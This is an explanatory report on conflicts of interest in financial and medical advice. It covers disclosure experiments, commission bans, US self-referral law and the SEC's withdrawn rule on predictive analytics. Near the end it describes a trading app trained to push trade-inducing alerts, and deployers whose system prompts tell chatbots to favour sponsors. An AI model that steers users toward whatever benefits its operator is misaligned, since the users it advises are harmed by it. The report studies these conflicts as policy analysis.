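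In the third experiment, advisors who kept the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 145, whether or not they had to disclose it. Mandatory disclosure still improved advice on average, because fewer advisors had a conflict to disclose.

### Reputation and competition

Advisors who expect to need future clients have another reason to be honest. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisors competed for clients who had to choose between two jars of coins. An advisor earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, and another 50 cents if that client then took jar A. After seeing what their own jar held and a rough value for the other, clients rated their advisor from one to five stars. Later clients could see the average rating. One extra star over a rival made a client about 32 percentage points more likely to choose that advisor.

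Without disclosure, advisors showed no significant bias towards jar A. When clients knew about the 50-cent bonus, advisors valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus than if it did not. Clients did not rate them lower for this. Given the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about the bonus were more likely to choose jar A, much like the choosers who took B in the die-roll experiments.

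Reputation therefore protected clients in this experiment, and disclosure undid some of that protection. However, the setting favored reputation. Advisors made most of their money from being chosen, whereas the broker's $3,000 on Fund B may be worth more to him than one client's good opinion. Clients also found out within minutes roughly how good the advice had been, while a fund's extra cost may take twenty years to add up. Only 36 people played the advisor, half of them with disclosure.

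### Is the deceit too easy to spot?

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most of these experiments make dishonesty unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt, for example, found that disclosure helped when clients received feedback and advisors could build a reputation. But they told advisors the true value to within a narrow range, and many advisors gave figures outside it, so clients who later saw the feedback could tell that the advisor had lied. In an experiment on penalties, clients who chose to punish bad advice could be sure of punishing any advisor who had given it. Sah has argued that disclosure works better in medicine because doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker reply that her medical advisors sometimes knew for certain which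 option was better, so the experiments show a reduction in lying and may be weak evidence about bias.

A doctor who consults for an opioid maker and prescribes its pills usually has an honest reason for prescribing them. Telling patients about her consulting fee warns them that she might be biased, but it is much less damning than evidence that she lied before.

Cain co-wrote the studies on the other side of this dispute, and some of them have the same weakness. In the die-roll experiments, conflicted advisors rated A as the better roll but mostly recommended B. The coin jars used by Cain and colleagues and by Deck and Tracy are a fairer test, because nobody can prove that an advisor who overvalued a jar did it on purpose. Disclosure made the advice worse in both coin-jar studies.

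The objection is weaker against *Nothing to Declare*. Its advisors knew the exact number of dots, so their bias was deliberate, but most of them gave up the conflict before giving any advice. Even a doctor who believes she is perfectly objective might turn down a consulting fee to avoid looking biased.

### Disclosure letters in the clinic

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, reported a randomized trial of 1,903 patients with appointments at a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. Every patient was due to see a doctor who had received more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year, but only some patients received a letter disclosing this. According to Deck and Tracy's summary, the letters made patients more aware of the payments but had no effect on whether they kept the appointment or on how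 much trust and confidence they reported.

Disclosure did not keep patients away from the doctor. That is reassuring for anyone who worries, as the court did in *Moore*, that disclosure will distract patients from their health, but less encouraging for anyone who expects patients to act on what they learn. But attendance is a crude measure, because it would not show whether patients who kept their appointments then questioned the doctor's choice of drug or felt obliged to accept it.

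Trust fell in the die-roll experiments but not in the clinic, perhaps because patients care less about such payments than researchers do. In one survey cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about the financial ties of researchers or their institutions. Many people accept that gifts might influence doctors in general but cannot imagine them influencing their own doctor. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2017) also reports that patients find consulting fees more acceptable than trips to a resort.

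### The register of payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires drug and device companies to report their payments and gifts to doctors. The government publishes these reports in a searchable public register called Open Payments. This resembles the disclosure by someone other than the advisor that eased the pressure on choosers, because a patient can look up a doctor without the doctor knowing.

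The register seems to have had the unintended effect of lowering trust in doctors. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019) used repeated surveys of 1,388 adults and a difference-in-differences comparison, and links publication to lower trust in the medical profession and in people's own doctors, whether or not respondents knew that their doctor had taken money. A register should help honest doctors by letting patients tell them apart from the others. The general fall in trust suggests that people heard about the payments without looking up their own doctor.

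The effect on payments depends on which payments one counts. Makers of hip and knee implants had been publishing what they paid surgeons since a 2007 settlement with the Justice Department, so researchers had figures from before the national law. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (2020) found that the law was associated with more payments to orthopedic surgeons, mostly food and drink, but with a lower median value, and with no differential change in research payments. The study presents this as a sign that transparency may be reducing undue influence. That would follow if influence grew with the size of the gift, but small gifts may also influence doctors, and the surgeons were getting more of them.

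Studies of all kinds of doctors are less encouraging. Deck and Tracy cite Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the federal law had barely changed average payments but had concentrated the money on fewer doctors. They also cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that in states that publish payments, the amounts fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more than $100. One explanation is that doctors who were getting only free lunches gave them up to stay off a public list, while those with large consulting contracts decided the money was worth being listed.

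There is less evidence on prescribing, and it comes mainly from state disclosure laws. Sah and colleagues cite research from 2012 suggesting that such laws were unlikely to change much. But Deck and Tracy report a 2017 study by Guo and Sriram, which found that a Massachusetts law had reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. Companies mostly promote branded drugs, so if disclosure had only stopped doctors from favoring their sponsors, generic prescriptions should have held steady or risen. Doctors may have become more cautious about prescribing in general, which could be good or bad for patients who need a statin.

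None of these studies shows patients using the register to choose a better doctor. Patients may have few doctors without ties to drug companies to choose from. In a 2007 survey by Campbell and colleagues, which Deck and Tracy cite, 94% of doctors had some financial relationship with a drug company.

### Who responds to a disclosure

Clients can use a disclosure well, but only under demanding conditions. Cain and colleagues gave some clients a second advisor who had no conflict, and those clients put less weight on the conflicted advice. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only when the clients received both opinions at once, knew which advisor had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A patient who has just heard one surgeon's recommendation rarely meets all three conditions.

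Disclosure more often helps by changing what advisors do before they meet the client. Sah and Loewenstein note that restaurants in Los Angeles improved their hygiene after the county made them post their inspection grades. Drug companies also spent less on marketing in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, after the District required them to report it. People who have to disclose something may even overestimate how closely anyone will look. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who is sure that the police can hear his victim's heart.

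Disclosure most reliably makes clients aware of the conflict. It can also persuade advisors to give up an embarrassing stake if they are able to. It does not reliably lead clients to better decisions, and it has repeatedly made advice worse when the advisor could not refuse the stake. For example, a surgeon can stop consulting for an implant maker once her patients can look up the fee. But if her hospital pays her for each operation, she still earns more whenever a patient agrees to surgery, even if she tells every patient about the payment.

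## Removing the stake: bans on commissions for financial advisers and on self-referral by doctors

When a payment is banned, clients don't have to work out what a disclosure about it means. Britain banned commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, and the United States had started banning certain payments to doctors decades earlier. Both countries' rules left some stakes in place, which makes it possible to see how advisors respond to those that remain.

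### Britain's ban on commissions for investment advice

Before 2013, a British adviser who recommended an investment fund commonly received a commission from the fund company of about 3% of the amount invested, then a "trail commission" of about 0.5% a year for as long as the client stayed in the fund. On a £50,000 investment, that came to about £1,500 at the start and roughly £250 a year afterwards. Insurers often paid more for sales of their investment bonds, while many investment trusts and index funds paid nothing. Clients funded the commissions through product charges, so the advice appeared to be free.

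The Retail Distribution Review (RDR), a reform by the financial regulator of the time, ended these payments for new advice on investments and pensions. It also raised the qualification standard for advisers, as Investment Executive notes. Advisers must now agree their charge with the client. The product company may deduct that charge from the investment and pass it on, but has no say in the amount. An adviser who charges £1,000 for a recommendation therefore earns the same from a cheap fund as from an expensive one.

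The ban did not cover mortgages or most insurance, and advisers could keep the trail commission on investments they had already sold. Transact (2026), an investment platform, reports that in March 2026 the regulator was still discussing the future of these payments. An adviser who receives trail commission on a fund sold in 2010 may lose it by recommending a better fund, so the exemption gives the adviser a reason to keep the client in the old one.

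The best evidence on product choice comes from a 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the regulator. Sales had fallen for products that used to pay high commissions and risen for those that had paid little or nothing. Product charges had dropped by at least the amount of the old commissions, but some clients were paying more for advice, so the total cost did not fall for everyone. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a shift away from high-commission products is what one would expect if commissions had been influencing the advice.

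### Who still gets advice

Opponents of the ban predicted that advisers would leave the business and that people with modest savings would go without advice. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. Satisfaction rose from 48% to 56%. Investment Executive reported that the number of advisers had grown about 4% from 35,000 in 2012.

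These figures rule out a collapse but do not measure the effect of the ban. The client comparison starts in 2017, more than four years after commissions ended. The adviser count starts in 2012, so it misses advisers who had already left because they expected the ban.

The same evaluation also found that 54% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest, about 8.4 million people, had received no formal support with investment decisions in the past year. The average client of an adviser had over £150,000 under advice. Among people with more than £10,000, 37% held all of it in cash and another 18% held over three-quarters in cash. In an illustration used in the FCA's research, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905.

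People in the industry call this the advice gap, meaning that many people who would benefit from advice cannot get it at a price they are willing to pay. If advising a new client takes £1,500 worth of work, that is 1% of the savings of someone with £150,000 but 10% for someone with £15,000, and few people would pay that large a share for advice on investing the rest.

Commissions had not clearly solved this problem. At 3%, an investment of £15,000 would have brought the adviser £450 at the start, far short of £1,500. The adviser could serve that client only by doing less work, waiting many years for trail commission, or covering the loss with the £15,000 earned from a client who invested £500,000. In that last arrangement, rich clients unknowingly subsidised poorer ones, and a ban on commissions makes this harder. But the FCA found that 67% of people who went without full advice thought they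 did not need it, and some of them may have been right. Price was a less common reason.

### Targeted support

Britain introduced a service called targeted support on 6 April 2026 to address the advice gap. Firms could already give general information, such as what a pension is, without the cost of a full review of the customer's finances, but they needed that review to recommend a particular course to a particular person. Targeted support falls between the two. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), it allows firms to make suggestions designed for a group of customers who share certain characteristics. For example, a pension company might suggest a lower withdrawal rate to everyone who is withdrawing money so fast that it will probably run out.

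Firms need a new permission to do this, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A rule quoted by Investment International (2025) also requires them to have reasonable grounds to think that the suggestion will leave the client in "a better position" than no support would. This test is easy to pass. Even the expensive Fund B would pass it against a savings account, so other rules have to steer firms towards Fund A.

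Baxter (2025), in *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*, reported an estimate that at least 18 million people would use targeted support within a decade. Only seven firms had applied by 26 March 2026, according to Penningtons' *Rethinking investor engagement* (2026). Transact says the scheme is aimed mainly at pension schemes, insurers and investment platforms, many of which earn more when customers hold more of their money in the firm's products. Such a firm can have a stake in what it suggests even if no outside seller pays it a commission.

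### Australia's exceptions

From July 2013, Australia banned "conflicted remuneration", which its law defines as any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence which product an adviser recommends to an ordinary client, or the advice more generally. The ban was already more than five years old when a royal commission reported, although *The Savings and Investment Union has had a bad start* (Lannoo, 2026) presents it as a response to that commission. The commission's findings are more useful as evidence of what happened under the ban.

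The definition is broad, but Parliament made several exceptions. Advisers could still take commissions on life insurance and keep receiving payments under arrangements made before the ban. Mortgage brokers, who come under separate legislation, continued to earn commissions from lenders.

Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's highest court, led the royal commission into misconduct by banks and other financial firms. In one of the worst practices described in his final report, delivered in February 2019, large institutions charged clients yearly fees for advice they never received. Some kept charging clients who had died. The money came from the clients rather than from commissions, and a commission ban encourages that form of payment. Clients would probably have noticed the missing advice if they had written a cheque each year, but the firms deducted the fees automatically.

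Hayne doubted that firms could manage a conflict of interest by telling their staff to behave well. He recommended ending the old commissions, cutting life insurance commissions to zero unless there was good reason to keep them, and having borrowers rather than lenders pay mortgage brokers. Parliament ended the old commissions on investments from 2021. Life insurance commissions remained, with a cap, and mortgage brokers kept theirs but took on a duty to act in the borrower's best interests.

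The ban also had little effect on firms that both gave advice and made investment products. In 2018 the Australian regulator reported that, at the five largest of these firms, about a fifth of the products on advisers' approved lists were the firm's own, yet 68% of clients' money went into those products. An adviser employed by a bank can favor the bank's fund without a commission, because the bank decides her promotions and provides her training and software.

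### Why the European Union stopped short

The European Union considered banning commissions, as Britain and the Netherlands had done. In January 2023 Mairead McGuinness, the European commissioner for financial services, was weighing a ban as part of a planned Retail Investment Strategy, as Jones (2023) reported for Reuters. By April she had dropped it. Agence Europe's *European Commission drops ban on broker inducements* quotes her as saying that this was not "a free pass for the financial sector".

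The industry defended commissions as a way to keep advice accessible. Eurofi's *Retail Investment Strategy* (2023), a summary of the Stockholm seminar where McGuinness made her announcement, records the argument that commissions pay for free advice, which lets people with different levels of wealth invest, and that in most EU countries the majority will not pay for advice upfront. The EBF, the European banks' federation, also warned of disruption to the financial sector. But commissions are partly responsible for the unwillingness to pay, because people who have never been billed for advice have little reason to think it costs anything.

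In May 2023 the Commission proposed a much smaller ban, on commissions for sales made without advice. *European Commission proposes insufficient reform to fix broken retail investment market* (2023), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, called this inadequate because it did not ban payments to advisers. The European Parliament's economic committee removed the ban from the proposal in March 2024, according to the Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Retail investment package* reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, also removed it.

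Negotiators for the two bodies agreed on a text in December 2025. It permitted commissions if the firm could show a "tangible benefit" to the client and disclosed the cost separately from other fees, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. Individual countries could still ban commissions entirely. Lannoo, who runs a Brussels research institute, lists further conditions, including that the payment must be proportionate to the service and must not jump when an adviser reaches a sales threshold. He thought these tests would be a nightmare for supervisors to apply. A ban requires supervisors to check whether the adviser received a commission, but this text would also require them to decide whether the client got enough in return, which is close to judging the advice.

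The governments endorsed the deal in June 2026 despite objections from the fund industry, set out in EFAMA's *EU Member States endorse Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). In November, Parliament rejected the investor-protection directive by 300 votes to 286, although its approval had seemed a formality. *Kapitalmärkte*, a German news report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, attributes most of the opposition to the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats, with parts of other groups also opposed. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, complained that the text would overload savers with information and lacked a ban on commissions. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, wanted simpler rules and told the Commission to start again.

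Mulder (2026), in the EU affairs newsletter *EU Friday*, blames the directive's defeat on the asset managers' lobby, which had asked MEPs to vote against it. But the make-up of the majority suggests that many who voted no wanted stricter rules. Parliament did adopt a separate regulation on the information sheets that come with investment products. The directive is now with the Council, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, Parliament's research service, and the older EU rules apply until somebody revives it. These rules forbid commissions for advisers who present themselves as independent, and allow them for other advisers if the payment improves the service.

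### Kickbacks and self-referral in American medicine

American law is stricter about doctors than about brokers, at least when the government is paying. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for referring patients or business that a federal health program will pay for. If a laboratory pays a doctor $50 for each blood sample, both the laboratory and the doctor commit the crime. Federal appeals courts have held that a payment can be illegal if even one of its purposes was to obtain referrals.

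The government has to prove what the parties intended, which is easy with a payment of $50 a sample and much harder with a consulting contract. Regulations known as safe harbors protect certain arrangements, including salaries for genuine employees and contracts that pay a fair market price for real work. A maker of hip implants may therefore pay a surgeon for design advice if the fee matches the work and does not depend on how many implants she uses, though she may still feel inclined to use them.

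The Stark law, named after the congressman Pete Stark, applies regardless of the doctor's intent. Congress passed it in 1989 for clinical laboratories and later extended it to other services, including imaging and radiation therapy. A doctor may not refer patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly serves people over 65, for any of these services to a business in which the doctor or a close relative has a financial interest. If the doctor does, the business may not bill Medicare for them. The patient's consent is no defence, whereas under *Moore* a doctor may keep the interest if the patient agrees to go ahead after hearing about it.

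A rule this strict would stop ordinary medical practice if it had no exceptions, because nearly every doctor has some financial tie to the place where she works. One exception covers services that a practice provides to its own patients, known as in-office ancillary services. It lets a doctor x-ray a broken wrist during the visit instead of sending the patient across town. Yee (2013), in *NEJM*, reports that it also allowed a group of urologists to buy a radiation machine, refer its own cancer patients for treatment on it, and collect the fees.

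### Urologists who bought radiation machines

In a 2013 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Jean Mitchell, an economist at Georgetown University, measured the effects of self-referral on the use of intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) for prostate cancer, a treatment for which Medicare pays a high rate. A urologist usually diagnoses the cancer and helps the patient choose among treatments, including surgery and various kinds of radiation. Many patients can also safely wait.

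Mitchell used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare urologists who acquired an ownership stake in IMRT, before and after they did so, with urologists who never had one. One comparison matched 35 private groups that acquired a stake with 35 that did not. The other matched 11 groups of owners with urologists employed at 11 leading cancer centers. The table gives the rates of IMRT use, as summarized by NEJM Journal Watch.

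| Urologists | Before ownership | After ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 35 private groups that became owners | 13.1% | 32.3% |
| 35 matched private groups without ownership | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| 11 private groups that became owners | 9.0% | 42.0% |
| Urologists employed at 11 cancer centers | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Among the private groups, use rose by 19.2 percentage points for the owners and by 1.3 points for the others over the same period. Before adjusting for the mix of patients, Mitchell estimates the effect of ownership as the difference, 17.9 points. On that estimate, about 18 of every 100 patients of the owners received the treatment because their urologist's group had a stake in it. The comparison with the cancer centers gives a difference of 32.6 points.

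The owners' use of other treatments fell as their use of radiation rose, according to The ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment*, so at least some of the men given radiation would otherwise have had another treatment. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found a similar pattern in national data. Between 2006 and 2010, self-referring groups increased their IMRT services for prostate cancer from about 80,000 to 366,000, while other groups performed fewer. Some of that increase came from more groups buying machines, so Mitchell's rates are a better measure of how individual practices changed.

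An association of urologists called Mitchell's data flawed, as Imaging Technology News (2013) reported. A more specific objection is that groups may have bought machines because they already planned to use more radiation. Matching groups on their past use does not rule this out. Mitchell also did not judge whether the treatment was appropriate for each man. Still, the owners and non-owners in private practice had started at nearly the same rate, so a change in medical opinion could explain the later difference only if it had reached the owners and almost entirely missed the non-owners.

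The GAO recommended that Medicare identify and monitor self-referral for the treatment. The federal health department disagreed with the recommendation.

### Where the stake goes after a ban

The evidence that a ban prices out poorer clients is weak, though the objection has some force. Many savers in Britain go without advice, but so do many in countries that allow commissions. The European Commission estimates that EU citizens keep about €10 trillion of savings in banks, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, even though most EU countries let sellers pay for the advice. In Australia the number of advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023. But the commission ban had already been in force for five years by 2018, and the fall coincided with new exam and degree requirements and with the large banks' retreat from giving advice.

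There is better evidence that the ban shifts the incentive elsewhere. Most British advisers charge a percentage of the money they look after. Suppose a client inherits £100,000 and could either invest it or pay off a mortgage. An adviser who charges 0.75% a year earns £750 a year if the client invests and nothing if the client pays off the mortgage. The ban removed the adviser's stake in which fund the client chooses, but not in whether the client invests at all, which may matter more. Percentage fees also reward advisers for keeping clients longer. The FCA's research found that people facing a complex decision generally wanted help just once, but King, in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'*, reports that 90% of clients were given ongoing advice.

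Pension transfers showed how harmful a client-paid fee could be. Some British workers are entitled to a guaranteed lifetime income from a former employer, which they can exchange for a lump sum. Most would do better to keep the income. For years after the RDR, many advisers charged for this advice only if the transfer went ahead, so they earned nothing if they told the client to keep the income. The commission ban did not apply because the fee came from the client rather than a product company. The FCA banned most of these charges in October 2020, nearly eight years after commissions had ended.

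Each of these bans was effective against the stake it targeted. Regulators can define a commission fairly easily because it has a payer, a recipient and an amount, and an adviser can give it up and still make a living. The American ban on time-limited sales contests works for the same reason. An adviser's wish to keep a client has none of these features, and a firm that sells its own products cannot give up its interest in selling them.

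Keeping such an interest away from the person who gives the advice may be enough. The cancer centers in Mitchell's study also earned money from radiation, but the urologists they employed did not own the machines, and their use of IMRT stayed at 8%.

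## The SEC's attempt to regulate what a firm's software optimizes, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 the SEC proposed to keep a financial firm's stake from influencing its software, much as the cancer centers kept theirs from influencing their urologists. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule for brokers and investment advisers, would have let a firm keep earning more from some products than others, but would have prohibited it from using software that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Predictive data analytics means software that looks for patterns in large data sets to forecast something, such as which customers will respond to a message.

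The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue the proposal, according to Powell (2023), but it never became law. It remains the closest American investment regulation has come to addressing the problem of an outcome-trained advisor, because it covered what a firm had set its software to achieve, while Regulation Best Interest concentrates on who gets paid.

### Apps, alerts and a robo-adviser's cash

The proposal grew out of concern about trading apps that use push notifications, prizes and on-screen celebrations to hold customers' attention. In 2021 the SEC asked the public about these features and received more than 2,300 comments. A professional game designer wrote that trading apps had turned a patient investor into a day trader, and that friends who used them "talk more like gamblers than actual investors".

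In 2022, Charles Schwab settled an SEC case over its robo-adviser, a program that chooses and manages a portfolio for the client. Schwab advertised the service as free of fees and said that a disciplined method determined the portfolios. The SEC alleged that the company had set the share of each portfolio held in cash at levels that guaranteed revenue to an affiliate. Holding cash reduces a portfolio's gains when markets rise. The SEC faulted Schwab for failing to disclose the arrangement, so accurate disclosure might have been enough to avoid the case. Under the 2023 proposal, Schwab would also have had to check whether the cash levels put its own interest first, and change them if they did.

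### What counted as a conflict

The rule would have applied when a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction", and the SEC defined both terms broadly. A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition included large language models and a spreadsheet that used past correlations to recommend a mix of assets. It excluded a web page that only displayed an account balance and a chatbot that only reset passwords.

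An investor interaction was almost any contact with an investor, including an advertisement, an alert or a trade the firm made in the client's account. It did not have to be a recommendation. A broker who read the software's output and then emailed the customer was also using the software in an interaction. The rule did not cover back-office work such as settling trades.

A conflict existed whenever the software considered any interest of the firm or its staff, however little weight it gave that interest. The firm then had to determine whether the conflict put the firm ahead of the investor. If so, it had to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. The only exception was for conflicts that arose solely because the firm wanted to open a new account.

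| What the software does | Conflict? | Must the firm act? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the adviser's possible performance fee next to the client's possible return | Yes | No, if the client does at least as well as when the software ignores the fee |
| Rejects investments with good returns for clients because the adviser's fee would be too small | Yes | Yes |
| Gives more prominence to investments that pay the firm more, over others that are as good or better | Yes | Yes |
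| Tells customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only once they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets | Yes | No, if the main purpose is to stop customers overreacting |

The last example is generous to the firm. Customers might need calming before anyone withdraws money, so a message sent only when the firm is losing fees looks more like an attempt to keep the fees than to calm customers.

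The SEC defended the broad definition of a conflict by pointing to software that weighs thousands of factors. A factor that favors the firm might have no effect on the output or might determine it, and the firm could not know which without checking. The proposal therefore required firms to test each covered technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically afterwards. The SEC set no timetable for the periodic tests, but it expected firms to test more often if their models "drift", meaning that the outputs change as the models process data unlike their training data. A model that keeps learning from its own results can magnify a small bias in this way. One method the SEC suggested was A/B testing, in which the firm runs the software with and without the suspect factor and compares the results.

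### An app that learns to make customers trade

Suppose a brokerage app charges customers nothing to trade, but the wholesaler that executes their orders pays the brokerage $2 per trade. The app can send either an alert whenever a share price jumps or a monthly summary. Customers trade six times a month if they get alerts and twice if they get summaries. Bad timing costs them an average of $1 per trade. The developer trains the software to send whichever message produces more trades, so it learns to send alerts. The firm then earns $12 a month per customer instead of $4, while each customer loses $6 instead of $2.

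The software has no information about the $2. But the SEC wrote that software can take revenue into account indirectly, for example by encouraging trades that make the firm money. The app therefore creates a conflict of interest, and it places the firm's interest ahead of the customer's because the alerts make the customer worse off.

The firm could eliminate the conflict by no longer rewarding the software for trades. Rewarding it for time spent in the app instead would not work if that time leads to trades, because the SEC specified that replacing a factor with a proxy for it does not eliminate the conflict. The firm would also have to retrain the model. The SEC's main example of elimination was removing the data that tells a robo-adviser which funds belong to the firm. That works for a program that looks up each fund's owner and adds points for the firm's funds, but a trained model may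 still prefer those funds because it has learned their names.

The firm could instead neutralize the conflict with what the SEC called a counterweight. Suppose the developer changes the software's score for each message to the firm's revenue minus k times the customer's loss. Alerts then score 12 − 6k and summaries score 4 − 2k, so the software sends summaries only if

4 − 2k > 12 − 6k,

that is, when k is above 2. Counting the customer's dollar equally with the firm's (k = 1) would leave the alerts in place, because the firm gains twice as much from them as the customer loses. Adding some concern for the customer is therefore not enough. The SEC's test was whether the interaction still put the firm ahead, and at k = 1 it does.

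The app can count trades within hours, but the customer's loss is much harder to measure because investment returns are noisy. Suppose alerts reduce a customer's return by one percentage point a year, and returns vary between customers with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a standard statistical test, the firm would need about 6,300 customers with alerts and the same number without, for a year. A popular app has that many, but an adviser with 200 clients could test only what the software recommends and would have to judge separately whether the recommendations were good.

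### Why the SEC would not accept disclosure

Under the proposal, disclosing a conflict to investors would not satisfy a firm's duty to eliminate or neutralize it. The SEC reasoned that because software interacts with investors constantly, draws on huge data sets and may adapt to each person's behavior, an accurate disclosure could be long, technical and soon out of date. The SEC also said that software can spread a conflict across all of a firm's customers faster than the firm can explain it.

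The argument from speed is weaker than the argument from complexity, since a firm can send a warning to a million phones as quickly as an alert. Because the software is complex, the brokerage could truthfully disclose that it earns money when customers trade, and a customer would still not know that the software chose this alert, at this moment, because people like her tend to respond to it. The SEC also noted that disclosure may not help when the problem is human psychology rather than missing information, which fits the coin-jar experiments.

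The SEC's other reason was that firms can do more about a conflict in software than about one in a person. A firm can run its software for the same client as often as it likes, with and without the $3,000 commission on Fund B, and if the advice changes, it can adjust the weights until the difference disappears. It can't run this test on a broker, who would remember the first conversation.

### Objections from the industry

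The law firm Dechert told clients in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* that the proposal would shift the emphasis from disclosing conflicts to removing them, and would require extensive governance and testing. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry association, objected to the proposal's "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

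The complaint that the proposal was too broad is easiest to make about spreadsheets. An adviser who used one to divide clients' money between shares and bonds would have needed written policies, a test, a description of the spreadsheet's material features and a yearly review, even if nothing in it favored the firm. The SEC replied that simple tools needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the formulas gave no weight to the firm's revenue, and that a firm could list all its basic spreadsheets as a single entry in its records. It refused to set easier conditions for small firms, because their customers need the same protection. This answers part of the complaint, but the cost of setting up the policies would still have been a greater burden for an adviser with 200 clients than for a large brokerage. The SEC could have exempted tools with a few visible inputs, none of them connected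 to the firm's income, and kept most of the benefit.

Regulation Best Interest already covered brokers' conflicts, so critics could also ask why brokers needed another rule. The SEC answered that the proposal would add to the existing duties, and that work to comply with one rule would help with the other. For recommendations, the two standards are closer than Dechert's contrast suggests, because brokers and advisers already may not put their own interests first, even after disclosing a conflict. The proposal would mainly have added a duty to look for conflicts inside the software. It would have made much more difference to messages that stop short of a recommendation. Robinhood, the trading app, had told the SEC in 2021 that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its business, in which customers choose their own trades. It also argued that investors can deal with conflicts that firms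 adequately disclose.

Opaque models posed the hardest problem. A firm that licenses a large language model may not know what data the developer used to train it, let alone whether that data favors the firm's products. The SEC acknowledged this, but a firm that could not identify the model's conflicts would still have to modify the model, restrict its use or stop using it with investors. The SEC suggested building in "explainability" features that show why the model reached a result. A firm that still could not tell whose interest came first should generally assume that its own did and add a counterweight in the investor's favor.

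A model's explanations may not reveal a conflict, because it can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer, just as a sincere adviser can be wrong about her own motives. Testing the model's behavior is more promising. A firm could describe two funds with the same holdings and fees, say that one of them is its own, and then swap the labels. If the model recommends whichever fund is labeled as the firm's, the firm has found a conflict without knowing anything about the training data. But such a test finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and the SEC wanted firms to identify every conflict. It asked for comments on whether to exempt models trained on very large collections, such as all the books in English, where the firm had no reason to suspect a bias towards itself.

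### The withdrawal and the rules that remain

The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others from the previous administration. Most observers had already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt them, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. The SEC's page on the decision, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would start any future attempt with a new proposal.

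Brokers and investment advisers therefore answer for their software under the rules that apply to their other conduct.

| What the software does | Main rules | May the firm keep its conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Fund B to a broker's ordinary customer | Regulation Best Interest | Generally yes, if it discloses the conflict and the recommendation is still in the customer's best interest |
| Recommends Fund B to an investment adviser's client, or buys it for the client | Fiduciary duty | Yes, with disclosure and informed consent, if the advice is still in the client's best interest |
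| Sends a broker's customers alerts that recommend nothing | Laws against fraud, and FINRA's rules on communications with the public | Generally yes, if the alerts are not misleading |

A firm that buys its software still has these duties. FINRA told brokers in 2021 that they remain responsible for supervising work they outsource, as the SEC noted in its proposal. Also in 2021, the SEC's examiners reported that nearly all the advisers they had examined that give advice electronically received a letter listing deficiencies. These were most often in the advisers' compliance programs, including policies and testing.

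The withdrawal matters most for the trading app. An alert that a share has risen 4% may be accurate, but the broker does not have to show that it serves the customer's interest unless it amounts to a recommendation. The broker can keep training its software to send whichever alerts produce the most trades.

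## Chatbots with sponsors: what models do with a conflict and whether telling users helps

A company that wants a chatbot to favor a sponsor can tell it to, whereas a brokerage has to train its software to make customers trade. The company offering the chatbot, called the deployer, usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. If the prompt names three airlines as sponsors, the deployer's stake is explicit, so researchers can add, remove or reword it and see how the advice changes.

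### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents them as a way to pay for the free version. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and ads in 89 countries. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model built for the purpose infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, runs auctions and places the ads.

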